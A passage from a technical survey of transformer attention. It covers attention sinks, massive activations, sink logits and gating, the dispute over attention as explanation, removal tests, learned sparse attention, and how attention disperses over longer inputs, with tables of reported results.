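Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and over many layers this can make their representations too similar, a problem called oversmoothing. Barbero and colleagues proposed another explanation for sinks in 2025, which is that they limit this mixing because a token that attends to the sink takes in almost nothing from the others.

Súkeník and colleagues tested the premise that denser attention makes tokens more alike. Their analysis shows that it does not have to, because suitable value and output matrices can counteract the averaging. However, this was rare in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, where the similarity between tokens rose in most heads as attention became more uniform.

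This explains why a head might avoid uniform attention, but not why it would use a sink, since tokens would also not mix if each attended only to itself. Súkeník and colleagues found that this diagonal attention is common in trained models, though less common than sinks. Their explanation is that training usually penalizes large parameters, and over a wide range of settings a sink needs smaller parameters than diagonal attention. This is compatible with the explanation based on the fixed total, since a head that outputs zero also mixes nothing.

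### Very large activations at the first token

In many language models, a few numbers in the internal representation of the first token are thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these massive activations, and some have proposed that they cause sinks. Sun and colleagues traced the connection through Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token attends only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way in every text and steer it towards one particular direction.
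2. An early feed-forward layer strongly amplifies that direction, which produces huge values in a few coordinates. Later layers inherit them through residual connections.
3. Before each attention layer, normalization scales the token back to an ordinary length. The huge coordinates now drown out the rest, leaving almost the same vector whatever the token was.
4. The key matrix turns this vector into a nearly constant key. A head whose queries point towards that key gives the first token a high score in every text.

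In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that between 98% and 99.9% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first in the input, across the seven models they checked. They also found that these activations arise in a single layer and that attention sinks appear in the next layer. This mechanism explains why, in *When Attention Sink Emerges*, the sinks in LLaMA and Mistral models disappear when the input is one token repeated many times. Every position then has the same massive activations, so none stands out.

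Attention sinks can form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained versions of their model with different types of normalization and without weight decay.

| Training variant, 7 billion parameters | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalization after each block, input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
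| Element-by-element squashing instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

With element-by-element squashing, the largest activation was 4% of its standard size, yet sinks were more common. Without weight decay, activations tripled and sinks became rarer. Massive activations are therefore one way to give the first token a distinctive key, but not a requirement. Head size mattered much more. The share of heads that were sink heads rose from 4.1% with 8 numbers per key to 46.0% with 128. Sun and colleagues argue that a larger head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from all others.

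### Giving heads another way to output nothing

If heads use sinks to output nothing, they should stop using them once they have another way to do it. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested this with a sink logit, one extra learned number b per head. The weights become

αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^b + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_T)).

The sink logit acts like an extra token whose value vector is zero, so the attention weights on the real tokens can sum to less than 1. In a model with 124 million parameters, adding it reduced the first token's share of the attention on real tokens from 6.0% to 0.5%. The first token's value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens without the sink logit and 0.99 times as long with it, because training no longer had to shrink that vector.

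The sink logit absorbed 31% of all attention, far more than the first token lost. The quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors received 36% of the attention in the standard model and 20% in the model with the sink logit. Standard heads therefore seem to put unneeded attention on many tokens with small values, so the first token's share understates how much attention has little effect. The sink logit improved validation loss by only 0.005.

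The pattern held in larger models. At 350 million parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 11% to 0.7%, and the extra term took 53%. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that includes a sink logit, the logit took between 34% and 48%.

In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead subtract an amount from every softmax weight and set negative results to zero. The amount starts at 1/n, where n is the number of available tokens, and training can adjust it. At the starting value, a head that spreads its attention evenly outputs nothing, so it no longer needs a sink to do that.

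Another option is a gate, which multiplies a vector by learned numbers between 0 and 1. Its effect on sinks depends on which token it is computed from. In Wang's 124-million-parameter model, a gate computed from each value vector alone left 7.1% of the attention on the first token. The gate suppressed that token's value, so the model could keep its sink without shrinking the value vector. In the 15-billion-parameter model, a gate on the head's output, computed from the attending token, cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) note in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that the production model Qwen3-Next uses this design.

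Sun and colleagues also found that gates remove sinks if the gates depend on the current token's representation, but not if they are fixed or depend only on position or the token's embedding. Standard softmax heads thus lack the ability to switch off their output for some queries and not others, and a sink lets them do this approximately.

### Sinks, large activations and uneven reading

Language models often use information at the start or end of a long text better than information in the middle. This weakness, attention sinks and massive activations can change separately, so removing sinks does not necessarily fix the other two. Besides the normalization results, Rizwan and colleagues cite a version of the output gate that used one score for all heads. It reduced massive activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token.

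In their own small models, an output gate halved the largest activation, from 74.9 to 36.2. The first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. This is weak evidence against gating, because the gates had barely learned to close, with an average value of 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the large model.

The gate did not make recall more even either. The models found facts near the start of the input more often than facts near the end, by 10.9 percentage points without the gate and 15.9 with it. Overall recall was close to chance, so it is much less certain that sinks are separate from uneven recall than that they are separate from massive activations. The separation from uneven recall is also untested on very long inputs, where it would matter most. Kimi K3 combines gates with linear attention and accepts a million tokens, but its technical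 report gives benchmark scores and no measurements of sinks.

### Selecting nothing, or selecting behind a sink

Sinks show that the token with the most attention weight is not always the most relevant one. They are weaker evidence against the idea that training teaches heads to select. In the trigger task, an accurate head puts nearly all its weight on the marker when there is nothing to fetch and moves that weight when the trigger appears, so it must correctly detect whether any token is relevant. The proofs that limit the weight left on unselected tokens don't cover this case, because their tasks always include something to select.

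Some heads in language models behave similarly. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary* describes earlier findings on a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2-7B has varied attention patterns on computer code but concentrates its attention on the first token on Wikipedia text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* tested this more directly in Mistral-7B. At the layers tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens harmed predictions more than switching the head off, so the ordinary tokens would have contributed noise.

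A sink doesn't prove that the judgment was correct, however. A head that attends to the first token in every text doesn't distinguish between inputs. Shi and colleagues also found that partly weakening sinks can improve a model. They masked some coordinates of the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without further training, and its score rose from 53.8 to 54.3 on the knowledge test MMLU and from 86.7 to 87.5 on a set of science questions. The gains are small and the masking changes more than the sink's weight, but the results suggest that standard training may put somewhat too much weight on sinks. Some sinks may also broadcast information to other tokens. Wang cites work that distinguishes these from sinks that let a head do nothing.

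A sink can also hide selection among the remaining tokens. In Mistral-7B, twelve recognizable patterns account for 82.7% of the attention outside the sinks. About half of the non-sink attention goes to the current token and nearby tokens. This shows the remaining attention is organized, but a preference for nearby tokens isn't evidence that they determine the answer.

Two corrections to the raw attention weights help separate these cases. One multiplies each weight by the length of the token's value vector. The other removes the sink and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. In an example with three heads, each head attends to 101 tokens, one of which is informative. The sinks' value vectors have length 0.05, and all others have length 1.

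| What the head does | Weight of the heaviest token | Heaviest token, weight × value length | Informative token, weight × value length | Informative token's share without the heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects behind a sink | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Selects nothing | 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Attends to an uninformative word | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

All three heads look alike in their raw attention weights. Rescaling the weights to exclude the sink identifies the head that selects among the remaining tokens. It doesn't distinguish a head that outputs almost nothing from one that fills its output with an irrelevant word, but multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector does. Rescaling alone can also mislead when the sink holds nearly all the attention, because a token with 80% of the tiny remainder still has almost no effect on the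 output.

Real sinks contribute more to the output than those in the table. In Wang's standard models with 124 and 350 million parameters, the first token's value vector was on average about 0.4 times as long as those of later tokens, although this average includes heads that don't use the first token as a sink. The output matrix can also stretch or shrink a value vector, so its length is best measured after that matrix is applied.

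Neither correction shows whether a head correctly selected nothing. Testing this requires pairs of inputs that differ only in whether a relevant token is present. When the token is present, a head that selects correctly should move its attention weight from the sink to that token, unlike a head that is merely inactive.

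## Can the low-weight tokens be removed without changing the answer?

If attention selects the tokens an answer depends on, a model should need the high-weight tokens but not the rest. Researchers test the first claim with comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when they remove the highest-ranked tokens, and the second with sufficiency, which measures how much it changes when they remove the lowest-ranked ones. A faithful ranking produces a large change in the first test and a small one in the second. Vashisht and Ramaswamy used both measures on their models with faster query-key learning.

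### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate began with classifiers that place a single attention layer on top of an LSTM. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained such models on film reviews, news articles, medical records and other texts, then changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held a large share. They also searched, text by text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but moved the output by no more than 0.01. The weights they found often differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times.

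One of Jain and Wallace's tasks was to recognize diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot. They suggest this is because a few words are highly reliable signs of the diagnosis. Of all their tasks, this one most resembles the theorems in which a single token determines the answer.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items by setting their attention weights to zero, rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 and rerunning only the final classification step. In models that attend to the sentences of a document, removing the sentence with the most attention changed the predicted class in about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset, compared with about 2% to 5% for a random sentence. The weights therefore carried some information about importance, but most predictions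 stayed the same without the top sentence.

They also removed items one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. One ranking used attention weights, and another used gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the decision. For 10 of the 16 models that mix information between words before attention, following the gradient ranking changed the decision after fewer removals than following the attention ranking in more than half of the documents.

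In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to the inference Jain and Wallace drew from alternative weights. A two-class model reduces its input to one number, so many ways of averaging the 179 words of an average-length review can give the same result. This shows that the explanation is not unique, but it may still be correct. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

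Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second model to match the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. It succeeded, though its weights differed less from the first model's than those found in the text-by-text search. They then used each model's attention weights as fixed weights in a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. The table gives this classifier's F1 scores, which combine the rates of missed positives and false positives. SST is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

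| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anemia task, the ordinary model's weights were much more useful than the alternative ones. They helped a different model that had no access to context, so they must identify words informative about the label. But the ordinary model did almost as well without them on some tasks. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM with equal weights throughout, its F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, though it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes.

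These results are consistent with each other if the texts are redundant. Attention can concentrate on informative words even when removing them wouldn't change the answer, because other words carry the same information. This is compatible with feature selection in the sense of finding a useful subset, but a high weight on a word doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

### Small weights can add up

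A low weight doesn't show that a token is dispensable either. Suppose an informative token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, so it adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output. Another 100 tokens split the remaining weight of 0.1 equally, and their value vectors have length 1. Each adds a vector of length only 0.001, but if these vectors all point in the same direction, their sum has length 0.1, slightly more than the informative token's 0.09.

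Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that takes this into account. The contribution of a token with weight α and value vector v to an output o is

α × (length of v / length of o) × cos(v, o).

The last factor, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The contributions of all tokens sum to 1, but a token's contribution is negative if its cosine similarity is negative. In the example, the results vary greatly with the directions of the 100 low-weight values.

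| Directions of the 100 low-weight values | Length of their sum | Contribution of the informative token | Contribution of the other 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other and to the informative value | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Cosine similarity of 0.2 between any two values | 0.046 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Same as the informative value | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Opposite to the informative value | 0.10 | −9 | 10 |

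In the last row, the contributions of the high-weight and low-weight tokens nearly cancel, and removing the low-weight tokens would reverse the direction of the output. The second row is closer to a real model, since Cunningham and Muça Cirone found an average similarity of about 0.2 between tokens other than the first in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In that row, the low-weight tokens together supply 28% of the output, but a test that removes them one at a time would miss this because each contributes so little.

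Across the heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in the contributions of tokens other than the first. Multiplying the weight by the relative length of the value vector raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine similarity instead gave 83%. So the earlier correction for value length helps, but the direction of the value matters more. For the first token, usually an attention sink, weight alone explained only 8%.

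### Removal tests in large language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone then ran removal tests on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, comparing four ways to rank tokens: by attention weight alone, by the weight times the value length, by that product divided by the length of the output, and by the full contribution. In every layer and head, they set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The full contribution gave the best ranking in both tests, and the attention weight alone gave the worst. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates when they chose the tokens by contribution.

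This is the best recent evidence that attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a language model uses. It is weaker as a test of selection, because the ranking averages each token's score over all later positions. A token that is decisive for one query and irrelevant to every other gets a low average, so the test would remove it even for the query that needs it. The main tests also kept the sinks, because removing them disrupts the model in ways that have little to do with what those tokens mean.

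*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested increasing attention to tokens instead of removing them. Dangal and Shakya added a fixed amount to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of four small language models. At the largest setting, the reported average attention at those positions rose by 16% to 24%. This had no clear effect on GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, appeared to harm the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. These words can still matter, since replacing the prepositions before a target word in OPT-1.3B usually hurt prediction of that word more than replacing the same number of content words.

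Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their internal representations, not through the amount of attention they receive. The experiment doesn't establish this, because training has already adjusted the attention weights to lower the loss. Near an optimum, a modest shift in either direction changes the loss very little, even if the weights are important. The samples were also small, with only two runs for each LLaMA model, and the researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens.

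### A position is not a word

Their conclusion does point to a difficulty in interpreting removal tests. After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions. By a middle layer, the vector at the full stop after "The acting was dreadful" may encode the negative sentiment of the whole sentence. A head that attends to the full stop and gives "dreadful" almost no weight would then still depend on "dreadful". Deleting the word from the text could change the answer, while ignoring its position in that layer might not.

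Jain and Wallace saw a similar effect in their LSTM models, which also mix words before attention. They scored the agreement between rankings of words by attention and by gradients, with 0 meaning no agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On IMDB reviews, agreement was 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for a model that processes each word separately. On newsgroup posts, it was about 0.1 for the LSTM and 0.65 for the simpler model. The attention weights apply to the mixed vectors, so they can accurately reflect which vectors the layer uses and still be misleading about which words matter.

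This problem doesn't arise in the one-layer theorems, because each position contains exactly one token. In deeper models, a result about low-weight positions in one layer doesn't automatically apply to low-weight words in the input.

### Models that read a small part of their input

Sparse attention tests selection at a much larger scale. It makes each query attend to only some of the earlier tokens, mainly to reduce the computation needed for long inputs. Older designs selected tokens by position, such as the most recent few hundred, while several recent language models learn which tokens to select.

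*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the influential method that DeepSeek introduced in 2025. A small extra network, the indexer, scores every earlier token for each query, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or about 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. Training starts from a model with full attention. At first only the indexer trains, learning to match the model's attention weights summed over all heads. Then the whole model trains with the restricted attention.

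Zan and colleagues reserve part of the 2,048 places for the first few tokens and the most recent ones. They report performance on par with full attention for models with 69 and 560 billion parameters. Sharing one layer's selection with the next substantially reduced quality unless the indexer was trained to serve both. This suggests that the tokens a model can skip differ somewhat between layers.

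*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with full attention. Its design, which the Chinese company MiniMax uses in its M3 model, selects blocks of 128 neighbouring tokens. The indexer scores each token, takes the highest score in each block and keeps 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the query. This is again at most 2,048 tokens. Each of the four groups of heads makes its own selection.

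Lai and colleagues trained three models with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout, another used sparse attention for all but the first 40 billion tokens, and the third (the converted model) switched from full to sparse attention late in training. RULER and HELMET test how well models handle long inputs. The scores at 128,000 tokens are for the converted model after further training on long texts.

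| Test | Share of input read by the last query | Full attention | Sparse almost from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | up to 100% | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | up to 100% | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | up to 100% | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 25% | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 6% | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
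| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 1.6% | 72.0 | not reported | 72.1 |
| HELMET, 128,000 tokens | 1.6% | 46.5 | not reported | 45.9 |

The model can read all of an input shorter than the 2,048-token limit, so equal scores on short questions are weak evidence that tokens can be skipped. The long tests are more informative. On average, sparse attention did about as well as full attention on them, or better, but it did worse on some tasks. On the part of HELMET that involves ranking and using retrieved documents, the converted model scored 32.5, compared with 34.6 for full attention.

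Newer DeepSeek models merge each group of neighbouring tokens into a single summary entry and then select among the entries, so the selection doesn't identify individual words (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). According to *StreamIndex* (2026), each entry covers four tokens, and the model reads 512 or 1,024 entries for each query. For an input of a million tokens, that is roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the text, plus a window of recent tokens that the model always reads.

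A fixed limit also doesn't measure how many tokens a query needs. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit with a function that gives some blocks a weight of exactly zero, so the number of blocks a query reads depends on their scores. Its models matched the accuracy of full attention while reading about 25% of the input on average. The other designs read 1.6% at 128,000 tokens, but the inputs and training differ, so the two figures don't show how many tokens are necessary.

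In smaller models, ignoring low-scoring tokens can even improve learning. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) compared attention patterns on eight tasks built from structured languages. Models that attended only to the highest-scoring tokens could learn considerably faster than those with full attention, and they generalized as well or better. Sparse patterns based only on position didn't have this benefit. On these tasks, the benefit evidently outweighed any harm from early mistakes in selecting tokens, which could persist because a token outside the top group receives no update to its score.

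### What skipping tokens proves

Together, these models show that a query in a long text can usually skip the great majority of positions in a given layer. The choice of positions also matters. In a smaller experiment, Lai and colleagues compared their method with a model that read the same number of tokens but always took the first block and the most recent blocks. That model had higher perplexity throughout training.

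Their experiments also give some evidence that attention weights rank tokens usefully. When the indexer learned only from next-token prediction, through its own extra output, the model retrieved information from long texts poorly. Training the indexer to copy the main attention weights improved retrieval, which would be unlikely if those weights were unrelated to relevance.

None of this shows that ordinary training with full attention had already found the right tokens. The indexer is trained to match the attention pattern, so close agreement between them is not independent evidence that the pattern is correct. The 2,048-token limit is also generous. If ten tokens matter, the model will read them as long as the indexer ranks them anywhere in the top 2,048. In the max-margin theorems, by contrast, the best token has to rank first and receive nearly all the weight.

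The rest of the model also adapts to sparse attention during training. It can learn to put information where the indexer will select it, for example by collecting a paragraph's content at one position. When Lai and colleagues let the indexer's training signal also change the main model, general performance gradually declined. They attribute this to the main model's attention becoming simpler and therefore easier to copy. Attention can thus become more predictable without selecting tokens any better.

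*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training sparse attention from scratch on sequences of 64,000 tokens, with no initial phase of full attention. A model can therefore learn which positions to attend to without first learning a full attention pattern. The report compares the result with earlier DeepSeek models that differ in size and data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sparse attention on quality.

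A more direct test of what a model learned in dense training is to keep its original weights. In *Composing Sparse Attention via Learned Grouping*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze several trained language models and added a small component that sorts tokens into groups. Nearby tokens can always attend to each other, but distant ones can only do so if they share a group. The table shows the effect on Mistral 7B, tested on books.

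| Pairs of tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.8 |
| 73% | 11.6 |
| 25% | 16.2 |

Keeping a quarter of the pairs raised perplexity by half, whereas models trained with sparse attention attended to under 2% of a long input with little loss. The comparison isn't exact, because choosing tokens by group is cruder than ranking them separately for each query, and the inputs here were much shorter. But Yao and colleagues also report that existing methods that rank tokens for each query raise perplexity by 5 to 10 points when they skip most of the input to an already trained model. Much of the success of sparse attention therefore probably comes from training the model to work with it. In a model trained with full attention, the low-weight tokens appear to matter more, at least in combination, than their individual weights suggest.

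## Does the selection hold for longer inputs, noisy labels and misleading tokens?

Removal tests mostly use inputs like those a model trained on. If a head has learned a rule for finding informative tokens, the rule should also work when conditions change. The simplest change is a longer input, which adds uninformative tokens without changing the informative ones.

### Why attention spreads out as inputs grow

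Let m and M be a head's lowest and highest scores, and let δ = M − m be their spread. For an input of n tokens, the softmax denominator is at least n·e^m and each numerator is at most e^M, so each token's weight is at most e^δ/n. Swapping the two bounds shows that each weight is also at least e^(−δ)/n. If δ stays fixed as the input grows, every weight shrinks at the rate 1/n.

Veličković et al. (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this happens in any trained transformer with a finite vocabulary whose heads attend to the whole input. The embeddings of a finite vocabulary lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map this region to another bounded region. Attention layers only average the values, so their outputs stay within the same bounds as the values. Queries, keys and their dot products are therefore bounded in every layer,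 however long the input is.

By the logit-gap formula, a gap of 9.1 gives one token a weight of 0.90 among 1,000 tokens but only 0.08 among 100,000. Keeping the weight at 0.90 in the longer input requires a gap of 13.7, because the required gap grows with the logarithm of the length. Training on 1,000-token inputs does little to add the extra 4.6, since the gradient is already small once the weight is near 1.

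The dispersion theorem is consistent with the max-margin theorems. It keeps the trained parameters fixed and lengthens the input, while the max-margin theorems keep the input length fixed and show that the gap grows without limit as training continues.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.7, which limits a single token to a weight of about 0.07 at that length. The largest spread was 14.8, which allows a weight of 0.9 in inputs of up to about 290,000 tokens. Dispersion therefore affects some heads at much shorter input lengths than others.

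They also trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention concentrated on the right item at those sizes, but spread towards uniform as they repeatedly doubled the set size. Forcing all the attention onto the top-scoring item after training doesn't fix this, because the top-scoring item is more often wrong in larger sets.

### One document among 10,000

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied the problem at a much larger scale in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a query, then output the code of the document that answers the query. The collection contained 256 documents in training and 500 to 10,000 in testing.

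The table shows results for web search queries, where the 10,000 documents contained about 950,000 tokens. The attention mass is the median across six heads that help find the document. The dense retriever is a separate model that compares the query with one vector per document, so documents don't compete for a fixed total of attention.

| Documents | Attention mass on the right document | Correct, language model | Correct, dense retriever |
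|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.82 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

Length alone explains only part of the fall in attention. A collection 20 times larger would divide the odds in favour of the right document by 20, which would lower its attention mass from 0.82 to about 0.19. The odds actually fell by a factor of about 2,800. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the right document's score fell relative to the other documents' scores.

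Its highest score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9. In this model, a document's tokens attend only to that document, so their keys hardly depend on the size of the collection. The drop must therefore come mainly from the query, which earlier layers build by attending to the whole collection. Dispersion in one layer seems to damage selection in later ones.

The larger collections were also harder because they contained more wrong documents that closely resembled a right answer. Each query had 24 such documents. The collection of 10,000 included all of them, while the collection of 500 included, on average, about one for every four queries. This difference probably explains much of the dense retriever's decline. The gap between the two models at 10,000 documents is therefore a better indication of the harm specific to attention than the language model's total decline.

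Some heads still ranked the right document first for queries that the model answered incorrectly. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads did this for 33% of all queries, while the model answered 18.8% correctly. With 10,000 documents, the 33% fell to 8%, so the ranking itself had largely failed. The layer's output vector was still almost two thirds as long as before, but the right document's share of it fell from 91% to 1%, so the output was almost entirely an average of irrelevant documents.

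The problem extends beyond small models trained for this task. Gollapudi and colleagues gave the same test to Gemini 3 Flash without any special training, and its accuracy fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000.

### More competitors for the same fact

In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions that each depended on one supporting sentence. They kept that sentence fixed and increased the background text around it from zero to 4,000 tokens.

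The number of tokens that outranked a supporting token grew about 50-fold. The supporting sentence's attention mass fell to 0.435 of its original value, and the share of its tokens that ranked among the 64 with the most attention weight fell by 64 percentage points. These are averages over all heads, including many that may not help find the fact. The models' accuracy in choosing among six answers fell by 10 to 23 percentage points.

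The probability that a given background token outranked a supporting token fell from about 0.45 to about 0.2. But there were about 110 times as many background tokens, so the total number of ranking errors rose. A selection rule can therefore become less able to find the right token even when it compares each pair of tokens more accurately.

Mudarisov and colleagues also made every head keep only its N highest-weight tokens, and looked for the smallest N that kept the average answer loss close to its original level. For Gemma-7B, N rose from 64 without background tokens to 760 with 4,000 of them. When they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, N was 32 in both cases. Much of the apparent need for extra tokens therefore came from the reduced total weight, not from lost information. Reduced total weight may also explain some of the harm that other researchers observed when they removed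 low-weight tokens from trained models.

### Scores that grow with length

Since the necessary gap grows with the logarithm of the input length, one remedy is to multiply all scores by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, first let a model learn a separate multiplier for every context size up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Nakanishi then built this curve into a replacement for softmax called SSMax:

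αᵢ = n^(s·zᵢ) / (n^(s·z₁) + … + n^(s·zₙ)).

Here zᵢ is the attention score of token i, and s is a number that each head learns. As the input grows, a token's weight approaches 1 if its score exceeds all others by more than 1/s. If all scores lie within 1/s of one another, every weight approaches 0 as the input grows. A head can therefore still spread its attention over many tokens when their scores are close.

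In a model with 162 million parameters, SSMax kept the loss low on inputs up to about ten times the training length, while the loss of the softmax version rose. However, before this test Nakanishi changed the positional encoding of all the models without retraining them. This change alone harmed the softmax model even on short inputs, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of dispersion. Replacing softmax with SSMax after training gave poor results on short inputs, but using SSMax for the last eighth of training recovered most of the benefit.

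In Gollapudi and colleagues' document task, SSMax raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The attention mass on the right document rose only from 0.002 to 0.02, because scaling also raised the scores of wrong documents that already scored high. Restricting later layers to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores in an earlier layer gave 18.8% accuracy. A learned sink term gave only 2.5%, since it adds a constant to a softmax denominator that grows with the number of documents.

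### Weights of exactly zero

Entmax addresses the other cause of dispersion, that softmax gives every token a positive weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, analysed how it behaves on long inputs. Its weights are

αᵢ = max(0, (a − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(a − 1)),

where the threshold τ makes the weights sum to 1. The parameter a controls how sparse they are. As a approaches 1 the function becomes softmax, and a = 2 gives a version called sparsemax. Adding a token whose score falls below the threshold leaves all the other weights unchanged, which is impossible with softmax.

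The table compares the methods when one token outscores all the others and the others are tied. The score gaps are chosen so that the top token gets a weight of 0.90 when the input has 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens | Softmax, gap 9.1 | SSMax, s = 0.43, gap 3.06 | Sparsemax, gap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

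If the top token scored at least 1 above every other token, sparsemax would give it all the weight at any input length. But in real inputs the other tokens' scores vary, and more of them are high by chance as the input grows. Entmax avoids dispersion only if the number of tokens above its threshold grows more slowly than the input.

Entmax can also exclude too many tokens. The range of random scores widens as inputs get longer, so entmax with a fixed scale becomes more selective and may give zero weight to tokens that matter. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head multiply its scores by the logarithm of the input length raised to a learned exponent, which can be negative. When they trained a language model with unconstrained multipliers, the curve that best related multiplier to length varied between heads, and a plain logarithm fitted many heads poorly.

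Their adaptive version reached 95.3% accuracy on associative recall with 65,000 tokens after training on inputs of only 64 tokens. The models in this comparison also used a positional encoding that improved every method. In language modelling, the adaptive version retrieved information more accurately than softmax at eight times the training length. This is strong evidence that a head can learn a selection rule that works far beyond its training length. It also suggests that softmax often causes ordinary transformers' failures on longer inputs, even when the learned ranking is good.

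### When the training labels are wrong

Unlike input length, which affects how well a learned rule works, wrong labels affect which rule the attention head learns. When a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, the overfitting is benign if the model still predicts well on new inputs and harmful if fitting the wrong labels makes it predict poorly.

The model of Magen and colleagues attends to noise tokens on mislabelled examples, and its overfitting is benign only if the signal-to-noise ratio is high enough. This ratio is ρ/√d, where ρ is the norm of a signal token, √d is the norm of a noise token, and d is the embedding dimension.

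After the first gradient step, the prediction head is a weighted sum of all training tokens. The same signal token appears in about half of the n examples, so its contributions add up, while each noise token appears only once and is almost perpendicular to the rest. In a training example's output, the part due to the signal is proportional to ρ², and the part due to the example's own memorized noise is proportional to d/n. The two parts are comparable when ρ/√d, the ratio of signal length to noise length, is of order 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, this happens when the signal token is about a hundred times shorter than a noise token.

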